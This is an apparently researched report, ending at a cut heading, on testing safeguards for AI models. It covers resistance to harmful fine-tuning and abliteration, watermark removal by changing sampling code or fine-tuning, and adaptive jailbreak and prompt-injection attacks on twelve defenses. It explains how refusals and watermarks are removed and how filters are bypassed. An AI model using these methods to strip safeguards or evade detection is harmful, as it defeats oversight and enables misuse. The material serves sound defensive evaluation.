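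The size of a delay is easiest to express as a ratio. Let B(h) be the smallest budget at which an attacked model reaches harmfulness h and still has most of its capability. Then

delay factor = B_defended(h) / B_undefended(h)

If the undefended model reaches 0.4 after 100 steps and the defended model reaches it after 300, the defense raises the attacker's computing bill by a factor of 3.

The left end of the curve can understate how far a short attack would get. Zloczower and colleagues used a 337-step warm-up, so at step 100 the learning rate had reached only about 30% of its peak. An attacker who planned to stop at step 100 would use a shorter warm-up and probably get further. To measure a short delay, the tester needs to run separate short attacks, each with its own learning-rate schedule.

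It's tempting to boil the curves down to one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply safety by capability at each point in the attack and take the area under the result:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

They correctly point out that a model that collapses at step 400 is more resistant than one that collapses at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. But the product doesn't show what went wrong. TAR came last of the eleven models they tested, with very high safety and very low capability, and Phi-3-Mini, which has no tamper defense, came first. A model that breaks as soon as someone attacks it also gets a low score, even though it is of no use to the attacker. The two separate curves show the difference between these cases.

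### Searching for the best attack

Zloczower and colleagues deliberately kept the recipe simple so that their results couldn't be attributed to a clever attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) let the attacker tune the recipe. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. Six train the model on harmful examples, two train it on harmless data, and one alters its internal activity while it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam.

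At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which trains the model on harmful examples combined with a manipulative prompt. It averaged 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82, so a tester who tunes a plain attack properly will miss little of the harmfulness. Larger models were no safer. With LoRA and 64 harmful examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

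The 10% cap matters because a search for harmfulness alone tends to find settings that severely damage the model's capabilities. Without the cap, the harshest settings for Qwen3-8B cut its exam score from 59% to 18%. The StrongREJECT judge scores answers on whether they refuse and how specific and convincing they are, so a model that has lost most of its chemistry knowledge can still score high by giving detailed, convincing instructions that wouldn't work.

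The exam is a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. When exam scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and instruction-following each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. But Hossain and colleagues used only 560 exam questions. For a model that scores 45%, the cap allows a loss of 4.5 points, and the standard error of one such score is about 2 points. A tester should therefore rerun any attack whose measured loss is close to the cap.

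The cap also has a loophole because it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack. CTRL and T-Vaccine, two of the defenses Hossain and colleagues built themselves, lowered the exam scores of Llama models from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing on an exam where most questions have ten options. An attack can hardly lower such scores by another 10%. It's better to set the floor from the undefended reference and to report how much the defense itself lowered the scores.

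Most of the other defenses barely changed average harmfulness. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, SDD and two others were within 0.04 of the undefended model's average. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two models tested.

These were strong attacks, and some of the defenses came from researchers who had weaker ones in mind. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a fairer contest:

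1. They limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and searched for its best settings against the undefended model.
2. They tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR to resist that attack.
3. They searched for the best attack again, this time against the tuned defenses, at both the weak and the full strength.

Tuning helped against the weak attack. Harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 with TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Booster on the base version of Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defenses.

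The 0.07 is a good result for a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers. The company can limit the number of steps and screen the data, so an attacker might well be held to 64 steps and get only a few harmful examples past the screening. With open weights, relying on the same figure means assuming that the attacker will keep to both limits, which they can ignore.

### Attackers who do not train

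All of these defenses are designed to resist fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that involve no training, prefilling and *abliteration*. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a single generic opening. Abliteration relies on the finding that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal activity. It edits the weights to remove that direction, after which the model mostly stops refusing.

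The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

For SEAM, abliteration raised the rate from 0% to 96% on AdvBench and from 1% to 93% on HarmBench, another standard set. It left the model's general ability nearly intact, with accuracy on a knowledge test falling from 63.0% to 61.5%. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning destroy the model, but abliteration involves no fine-tuning, so it didn't trigger this defense.

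Prefilling looks weak here, probably because generic openings are among the least effective, as Struppek and colleagues had found.

The abliteration figures favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as a success if any version worked. When they picked one version in advance using other requests, SEAM still complied with 58% of BeaverTails requests, so its failure doesn't depend on the number of tries. TAR complied with 6%, barely more than with no attack.

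That makes TAR look fairly resistant, but two other results raise doubts. TAR scored 47.4% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. In a later experiment in the same paper, with the same base model and benchmark, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. The paper also gives conflicting HarmBench figures for TAR, with 33% in one table and 77% in another.

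*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) supports the same conclusion for three other models: a small model with safety built into its original training, a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. One attack combined malicious system prompts with prefilling, and another removed refusals from the models' internal activity. Harmful answers increased substantially, though the abstract gives no rates. The study recommends testing prompts, internal activity and weights before release. A 2026 article on guardrails in CTC Sentinel, the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, also calls for testing resistance to abliteration before developers release a model's weights.

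Kuo and colleagues also propose a fix, *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART). During training, ART abliterates a copy of the model, measures how readily that copy produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original so that abliterated copies produce them less readily. On a small Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. With ART alone, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

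ART had no effect on fine-tuning attacks against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Combined with TAR, it reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 76.6% to 43.0% and of abliteration from 99% to 67%, but an attacker who can choose between the two still succeeds on about two requests in three. ART is also a look-ahead defense, but it simulates a different attack, so there's no particular reason to expect it to stop edits it didn't simulate.

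### What a tampering run costs

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have found that even the best methods last for only several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, since a step usually processes a batch of several examples and a run may use each example more than once. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues, for instance, used 9,000 distinct examples, or 27,000 counting repeats, over 3,375 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison from Casper and colleagues but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

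The gap is still real, because TAR's developers reduced the number of attack steps they claim it resists from thousands to hundreds. Developers who report how large an attack their safeguard resisted should give the number of steps, the batch size and the number of distinct examples, so that readers can convert between them.

These attacks are cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $50 a run, a 40-trial search like the one in *TamperBench* would cost $2,000. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Their software can do this to models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Abliteration needs even less computing because it involves no training.

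The only cost figure for a recent large model is second-hand. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model, in which researchers spent less than $500 on computing for a fine-tuning demonstration.

Besides computing power, the attacker needs some skill and some harmful training data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data are. They can't be much of an obstacle to removing refusals, which can be done with 51 examples. Restoring specialist knowledge that a model really lacks might take data that are harder to find.

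Attackers tend to gain more from removing safeguards when the model is larger. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's accuracy on questions related to dangerous knowledge by how often it answered dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised this product more for larger models, because those models had more dangerous knowledge for the safeguards to block.

### Whether delay is worth having

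Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning instead of preventing it. Even this may overstate the defenses' effect, because the delay was often short. In most of the study's runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

A longer delay would deter people with little patience or skill, and would make an honest developer less likely to remove the safeguard by accident. It could also be enough for a hosted fine-tuning service, where the provider decides when training stops. If a defense lasts 500 steps and the provider allows 100, training ends before the defense fails.

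The case for delaying attackers is much weaker for open weights. A safe that resists drilling for 30 minutes is useful because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody will interrupt a stranger fine-tuning a model at home. The delay would have to last until something else reduced the risk, such as a software company fixing the flaws that a misused model could exploit. That takes days or months, while the delays in these tests were minutes or hours of computing.

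Copying weakens the defense further. Suppose 1,000 people want a version of a model without its refusals, and removing them costs $50. A defense with a delay factor of 10 raises the price to $500, but only one person has to pay it, because that person can upload the result for everyone else to download for free. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Removing the refusals therefore has to cost more than the most determined person is willing to spend, and the cost to a typical attacker matters little.

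*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a more ambitious goal for tamper resistance, which is to make removing a safeguard closer in effort to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. That delay would be well worth having, because few people can afford to train a large model from scratch. If a model costs $10 million to train and $50 to strip of its refusals, raising the cost of removal to the cost of retraining would take a delay factor of 200,000.

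## Testing watermarks when the user controls generation

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that the right detector can recognize. It can help a newspaper or a teacher find out that a machine wrote something, though it doesn't prevent misuse. Developers usually test a text watermark by generating marked text, editing it and checking whether the detector still finds the pattern. These tests all start with marked text, but a user who has the model's weights can generate text with software that doesn't add the mark.

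### The green-list watermark

The standard example is a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The green list holds a share γ of all tokens.
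2. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every green token.
3. It samples a token as usual and makes a new split for the next one.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If green tokens would have come up 25% of the time, a δ of 1.1 raises that to about 50%. Adding δ makes little difference where the model is almost certain of the next token, which is why computer code is hard to mark. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested this kind of watermark on two models, with a detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 1,000. The detector caught more than 99% of marked passages in the style of scientific papers, but only 49% of marked Python code on one model and 41% on the other.

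The detector needs the key but not the model. It counts the green tokens s among the T tokens of a text and calculates

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here γT is the expected number of green tokens in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. So z is how many standard deviations the text's green token count is above γT.

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, chance would produce 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the watermark raises the count to 100, z is about 8.2. If an editor who doesn't know the key then replaces 40% of the tokens, half of the 120 surviving tokens and a quarter of the 80 new ones should be green, for a total of 60 + 20 = 80.

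| Text of 200 tokens | Green tokens expected | z |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, unedited | 100 | 8.2 |
| Marked, 40% of tokens replaced | 80 | 4.9 |
| The same edit, counting its effect on neighboring tokens | 68 | 2.9 |
| Same model, ordinary sampling | 50 | 0 |

The third row is lower because each split depends on the previous token, so replacing a token also changes the split used to check the next one. If the replacements are random, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of tokens survive along with their predecessor. A detector that allows one false alarm in 1,000 needs a z of about 3.1, so 4.9 is well above the threshold and 2.9 is just below it. A designer can remove the dependence on the previous token by using the same green list throughout, but an attacker can work out a fixed list more easily.

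### Surviving edits and being there at all

The last row of the table has nothing to do with editing. Someone ran the same model with ordinary sampling code, nobody added δ to anything, and the detector has nothing to find. Developers who write that a watermark is robust often merge two claims, that the mark survives edits and that the model's text has the mark to begin with. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of catching a text is

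P(caught) = P(marked) × P(mark survives | marked)

An editing test measures only P(mark survives | marked), the probability that a watermark survives editing if the text was marked in the first place. P(marked) is 1 in such a test because the tester generated the text with the marking code switched on.

That is fair for a hosted model. Anthropic, for instance, marks text from its newer Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source Google DeepMind method that slightly influences the choice of tokens, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn the mark off. Users can rewrite the text afterwards, but Anthropic controls the sampling, so P(marked) is close to 1 for those models. CyberInsider reports that the text mark also applies when customers reach supported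 models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

With open weights, the user controls P(marked). Both the green-list method and SynthID-Text are *sampler-based* watermarks, which change how the software picks tokens and leave the model's weights alone. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that an attacker with the code can rewrite the sampling step and get the original, unmarked model back with no loss of quality. That makes a sampler-based mark even easier to remove than refusal training, which takes some fine-tuning or writing the start of the model's answer for it. Text can also go unmarked without any bad intent, since Gu and colleagues observe that a user's software may leave the watermark off by default or not support it.

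Image watermarks can have the same weakness. A developer can release an image generator with a script that first produces the picture and then calls a separate function to write an invisible mark into the pixels, as the script for the first Stable Diffusion release did. The mark might survive compression, cropping and even printing and scanning, but the image model works without that function, so anyone who leaves out the call or uses different software gets an unmarked picture.

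### Teaching the model to mark its own text

The obvious repair is to put the mark into the weights, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text. Gu and colleagues did this by *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher was Llama-2-7B with the watermarking code switched on, and the student started as a copy of the same model without it. In one version, the student learned to minimize the average over many text positions t of

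D_KL( P_teacher+mark(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ P_student(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )

which is the gap between the teacher's watermarked probabilities and the student's own. In the other version, the teacher wrote 640,000 marked passages and the student trained on them as ordinary text.

The researchers then generated 5,000 passages of 200 tokens from each student with ordinary sampling. They report the median p-value. A passage's p-value is the chance that an unmarked text would look at least as marked as that passage.

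| What the green list depends on | Marking code | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The previous token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The previous two tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The student learned the simple patterns well but barely learned the one that depends on two tokens, although training the student on probabilities for five times as long lowered the median to 0.012. The fixed list that is easiest for a student to learn is also the easiest for an attacker to discover.

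The learned mark survived random changes to about 20% to 30% of tokens. It also survived every sampling setting tested, including temperatures from 0 to 1, and became stronger as the temperature fell. Higher temperatures should weaken it, because a temperature of 2 reduces a learned boost of δ to δ/2.

Further fine-tuning on ordinary web text removed the watermark. The text came from the same collection the researchers had used for distillation, so the attack required no special knowledge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *WAPITI* that as few as 500 steps can be enough. Gu and colleagues suggest that the method could still suit chat models, which users are unlikely to fine-tune further. This now looks optimistic, since people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models just to disable their safeguards. Someone who does that may well weaken the watermark without knowing it was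 there.

Distillation also works badly on specialized models. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of combining it with fine-tuning for mathematics. The resulting models scored close to zero on grade-school problems, and their text was barely distinguishable from unmarked text. Chen and colleagues instead distill the mark into a general base model, record how the weights changed, and add that change to the specialized model. They argue that this resists fine-tuning because an attacker who trains the mark away also loses the specialized skill. But that deters only attackers who need the skill. Someone who wants unmarked prose can use the original general model, if it is public.

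### A watermark with a proof

Christ and colleagues describe their scheme as "unremovable", under stated assumptions. It changes the *biases* of the model's last layer, which are fixed numbers that the layer adds to each token's score in every context. To mark the model, the developer draws a random number Δᵢ for each token i from a normal distribution with mean zero and adds it to that token's bias. This makes some tokens slightly more common and others slightly rarer. About 300 tokens of text are enough to detect the mark. The detector adds up Δᵢ over the distinct tokens in the text, and a high total indicates the mark.

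The proof treats the list of biases as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each token in the vocabulary. The released point differs from the original by Δ, and the attacker wants to undo that shift without changing the biases so much that the text becomes bad. An attacker who doesn't know the direction of Δ has to guess. With tens of thousands of dimensions, a guess is almost perpendicular to Δ, so the attacker needs a very large step to undo even a little of the shift. Adding the watermark takes a change whose length grows like √n, while removing it takes one that grows like n/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, removal takes a change roughly 60 or 70 times as large, leaving out constant factors.

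The result depends on what the attacker knows. Christ and colleagues assume that, once the attacker has seen the released model, their remaining uncertainty about the original follows a normal distribution centered on the released model, so they can't tell in which direction the original lies. For the mark in the text, the proof also assumes that the attacker changes only the last-layer biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who succeeded by making other changes could use the result to learn how to change the biases, but they leave the formal extension to future work.

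In experiments on two OPT models, the strongest attack, which disturbed the model's parameters, lowered the detection rate to 50% only after text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100. That is a good result against an attacker who really doesn't know the original.

Real attackers often know more than the proof assumes. If the developer once released an unmarked version, the attacker has the original. The architecture can also reveal what the original weights were. Llama models, for example, normally have no output biases, so an attacker who found some in a marked copy could guess that the originals were all zero and delete them. This wouldn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the attacker's uncertainty about the original is centered on the released model. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that they must limit what the attacker knows, because an attacker who knows enough about good text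 can train an unmarked model. "Unremovable" is therefore a reasonable name for what the theorem proves, but it could mislead people if used to advertise a released model.

### OpenStamp

*OpenStamp*, from August 2026, puts a version of the green list into the weights without retraining the whole model. At each step, a language model has an internal state h, and its last layer multiplies h by a matrix U to get a score for every token. Bakshi and colleagues replace U with U + ΔW, where

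ΔW = G · S · P

P acts first, rearranging the internal state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. S then uses the result to choose among a fixed set of green lists, usually blending several, and G adds the boost δ to the tokens on the chosen lists. Because the choice depends more on meaning than on exact words, a paraphrase tends to get similar lists and so keeps more of the watermark.

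The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original:

LLR = (1/T) · Σₜ log( P_marked(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / P_original(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )

Unlike z, this score has a typical value for unmarked text that varies with where the text came from, so a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on news stories may give a different rate on school essays. Anyone who plans to accuse people based on the score should measure false alarms on the kind of writing they will be checking.

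Bakshi and colleagues also tested what happens when users modify the model. Many users *quantize* a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper computer. Others fine-tune it to follow instructions. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught for Llama-2-7B at a 1% false-alarm rate. GaussMark is an earlier method that adds random noise to some of the weights.

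| Watermark | As released, news text | 4-bit quantization, news text | Instruction tuning, news text | Instruction tuning, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Christ and colleagues' scheme | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

Quantization did almost no damage to OpenStamp's watermark. After instruction tuning, detection was still perfect on news text, but the detector missed about 30% of the answers to instructions, which are what people would use the tuned model for. On Mistral-7B it missed more than half. Some of the gap may arise because answers leave the model less choice of words than news stories do. Either way, results from news text alone are a poor guide to how well the detector would work on a chatbot.

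The researchers also tried to remove the watermarks by fine-tuning the marked models on web text for up to 2,500 steps. All four watermarks weakened as training went on, and OpenStamp held up best. These runs used LoRA, so they cover only one of the training methods an attacker could use.

Another attack replaced the last layer with random numbers and retrained it. After 800 million tokens of training, the text was still far worse than the marked model's, with a perplexity of 352 compared with 15. (Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower is usually better.) This shows that retraining the layer from scratch takes a lot of training, but an attacker has little reason to do that, because fine-tuning can start from the marked layer, which is already almost right.

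OpenStamp depends most on the original U staying private. Anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover ΔW. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say the method doesn't apply to models whose original weights are already public, but they released marked versions of four popular open-source models. These are useful for research, but a person who wants unmarked text can download the originals. A developer has to mark a model before its first release and then never publish, leak or sell the unmarked copy.

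### Can any watermark last?

Christ and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a sufficiently strong attacker can remove any watermark from a language model. The general argument needs four premises:

1. The detector rarely flags unmarked text. So of all the good answers to a request, only a small share look marked.
2. The attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer.
3. The attacker can make small random changes that often leave the answer good.
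4. Enough of these changes can turn one good answer into practically any other.

Without needing the key or the detector, the attacker starts with a watermarked answer, keeps changing it, and undoes any change that makes it worse. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers, so by premise 1 it probably looks unwatermarked.

Premise 1 is hard to give up, because a detector that often flags innocent people's writing is useless. The other premises depend on the attacker's abilities and patience. An attacker can easily judge a limerick but may need an expert to judge a long technical report. Small changes nearly always break some texts with a rigid form, although such texts also leave little room for a watermark. Each document may also take a great many rounds of changes, so the argument doesn't rule out a watermark that catches people who make one quick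 attempt to disguise a text.

Bakshi and colleagues tested one quick attempt at removing the watermark, in which another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, paraphrased the marked text once. The detector still caught 90.7% of OpenStamp text from Llama-2-7B and 79.1% from Mistral-7B, which was better than the results for any of the other watermarks. But the paraphrasing model was itself free to download and about twice the size of the marked models, so someone who had it could have used it to write the text in the first place.

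The impossibility argument is almost irrelevant to open weights. It concerns an attacker who has to remove the watermark from existing text, which is harder than changing the sampling code or the model, if such a change avoids the watermark altogether.

### What to test

A test of an open-weight watermark should measure P(marked) before it measures anything else.

1. Run the release in two or three popular programs at their default settings, and record how much of the output carries the mark. For a sampler-based mark, programs without the marking code will produce none.
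2. For a mark in the weights, repeat this after quantizing the model, after ordinary instruction tuning, and at temperatures above 1.
3. Fine-tune the model on unmarked text, varying the training recipe as for any other safeguard, and check that the model still writes well when the mark disappears.
4. Use the kinds of text that people will actually generate, including short answers and code.
5. Only then edit and paraphrase the text that carries the mark.

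The false-alarm rate needs a separate test on human writing and text from other models. Tests also need to account for text length, because z in the green-list example grows with the square root of the number of tokens, T. A 50-token passage with the same share of green tokens has a z of only 4.1 before anyone edits it.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the duty, which is probably when the transition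 period ended.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that their measures are adequate. The Commission says about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. For pictures, audio and video, signatories normally add both a signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for texts longer than 200 tokens, and shorter texts are exempt. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers, and that one of the drafting chairs said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

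Signatories to the Code of Practice also have to test robustness to operations including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation, and deliberate attempts to remove or copy the mark. All of these act on content that already has a mark, and the Code doesn't list switching the watermark off. It does say that testing should take place under conditions "representative of real-world use", and for an open-weight system it would be sensible to read this as including other people's sampling software.

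### What the rules ask of open-weight developers

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that generate content, such as chatbots and image apps, but not to the general-purpose models they are built on, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, William Fry, notes that an open-source license doesn't exempt a system. So a developer who publishes an image app has to mark its output even if the code is open source, but one who publishes only model weights has no direct duty to mark anything.

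The duty then falls on whoever builds a product from the weights. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies an existing system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. The Act also requires anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, unless they do so in a purely personal, non-professional capacity.

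An early draft of the Code of Practice suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version only encourages model developers to mark "at the model level", and defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. It uses "model watermarking" to mean adding the mark during generation, which would include a sampler-based mark that a user can leave out. The change is understandable, since a strict rule would have required marks in the weights that survive fine-tuning, which no one can yet make reliably.

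The Code of Practice normally requires signatories to forbid users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough. It states that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". It also relaxes the rules on protecting signing keys when a system runs on the user's own machine, where it may be impossible to keep a key secret.

### Whom a watermark catches

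These rules and methods work best on people who use a hosted service and make little effort to hide that their text is machine-written, such as a student who pastes in a generated essay or a marketing firm that forgets to disclose a generated article. They also cover companies that build products on open weights and obey the law. They don't cover people who run open weights with ordinary sampling code, whether to hide something or because they have never heard of watermarks.

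Suppose a propaganda campaign produces 1,000 fake articles, 700 with hosted services that watermark everything and 300 with open-weight models that don't watermark. A detector that finds 95% of watermarked articles catches 665, or about two-thirds. If the campaign's staff learn about the watermark and move another 400 articles to the open-weight models, the detector catches 285, though an editing test would give 95% in both cases.

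Finding a watermark is therefore much more informative than not finding one. A newspaper that treats unmarked articles as human-written will be wrong most often about articles from people who deliberately avoided the mark. The Code of Practice lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and the police, because the results can mislead. This is sensible, though experts also need to remember that a negative result means very little.

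Even a positive watermark test can identify the wrong source. Gu and colleagues collected watermarked answers from a version of Llama 2 that had refused every harmful question in their test, and trained another model on them. The new model answered 71% of the harmful questions. The watermark test gave those answers a median p-value of 0.002, so a detector would often have attributed them to the original model, which had refused those questions. The attacker needed only the original model's answers, so hosting the model instead of releasing its weights would not have prevented this. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can be evidence that a machine wrote a text, but that nobody should use it to blame a particular model.

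## Checking what the evaluation harness takes for granted

Researchers who start a watermark test with watermarked text assume that the user's software adds the watermark. Anyone who builds an evaluation harness makes similar assumptions about the attacker's tools, mostly in code that few readers of the results open.

| Choice | What testers often fix | What an attacker can do instead |
|---|---|---|
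| Attack set | Prompts published before the defense existed | Write new ones after studying the defense |
| Tuning | A general-purpose attack at its default settings | Adjust the attack until it works |
| Number of attempts | One per request | Keep trying, up to any limit the provider enforces |
| Prompt format | One template | Use any format the system accepts |
| Grading | An automatic classifier, or the first letter of the answer | Read the whole answer and judge whether it's useful |
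| Surrounding tools | Simple generic code | Add memory, software tools or other models |

The attacker makes several of these choices even when the provider runs the model. A customer of a hosted chatbot can't change its weights or delete its filters, but still decides what to type and how often. So claims about hosted models can also rest on a compliance assumption.

### Twelve defenses and attackers who adapt

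In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email.

Researchers usually test such defenses with a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose automated attack on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues instead used attacks that respond to the defense. Each attack repeats a loop, which is to propose some text, score how the defended system responds, select the best candidates and use them to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways:

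- A gradient attack uses the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would help. They used it against only one defense, because such attacks are still unreliable on text.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second model to write attacks. It ran 32 sessions per target, with five attempts to improve in each.
- A search attack has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising candidates, eight at a time, for up to 800 queries to the defended system.
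- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the main result of the automated attacks on each defense.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
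| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | 90% or more each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
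| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These attacks didn't need many queries. For the search attack, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack on models with no defense, and the results show what was wrong with the older tests. The fixed attack in the next table is a template that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools such as email and calendars. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

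| Model and defense | Fixed attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A developer could have added a filter that does nothing to that model, run the same attack, and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%.

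PIGuard made the search attack less successful, but it also stopped Gemini from doing nearly half of its ordinary work. Spotlighting looks better on GPT-5 Mini, where it cut the search attack's success from 75% to 47% without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which fits their other three models but fits this result less well. However, the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and they ran it once per scenario. They expect that the search would also beat GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget.

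In the 29 scenarios attempted by both human contestants and the automated search attack, at least one contestant always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat overstates the contestants' advantage because it counts them all as one attacker. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

When the search attack faced a filter, the tests gave it the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The score makes it much easier to improve a failed attack, but a provider could withhold it. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because injection can't succeed against them in most of these scenarios. So the study is strong evidence against relying on old prompts to test defenses, but it doesn't show that every defense fails.

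### When the original attack was too weak

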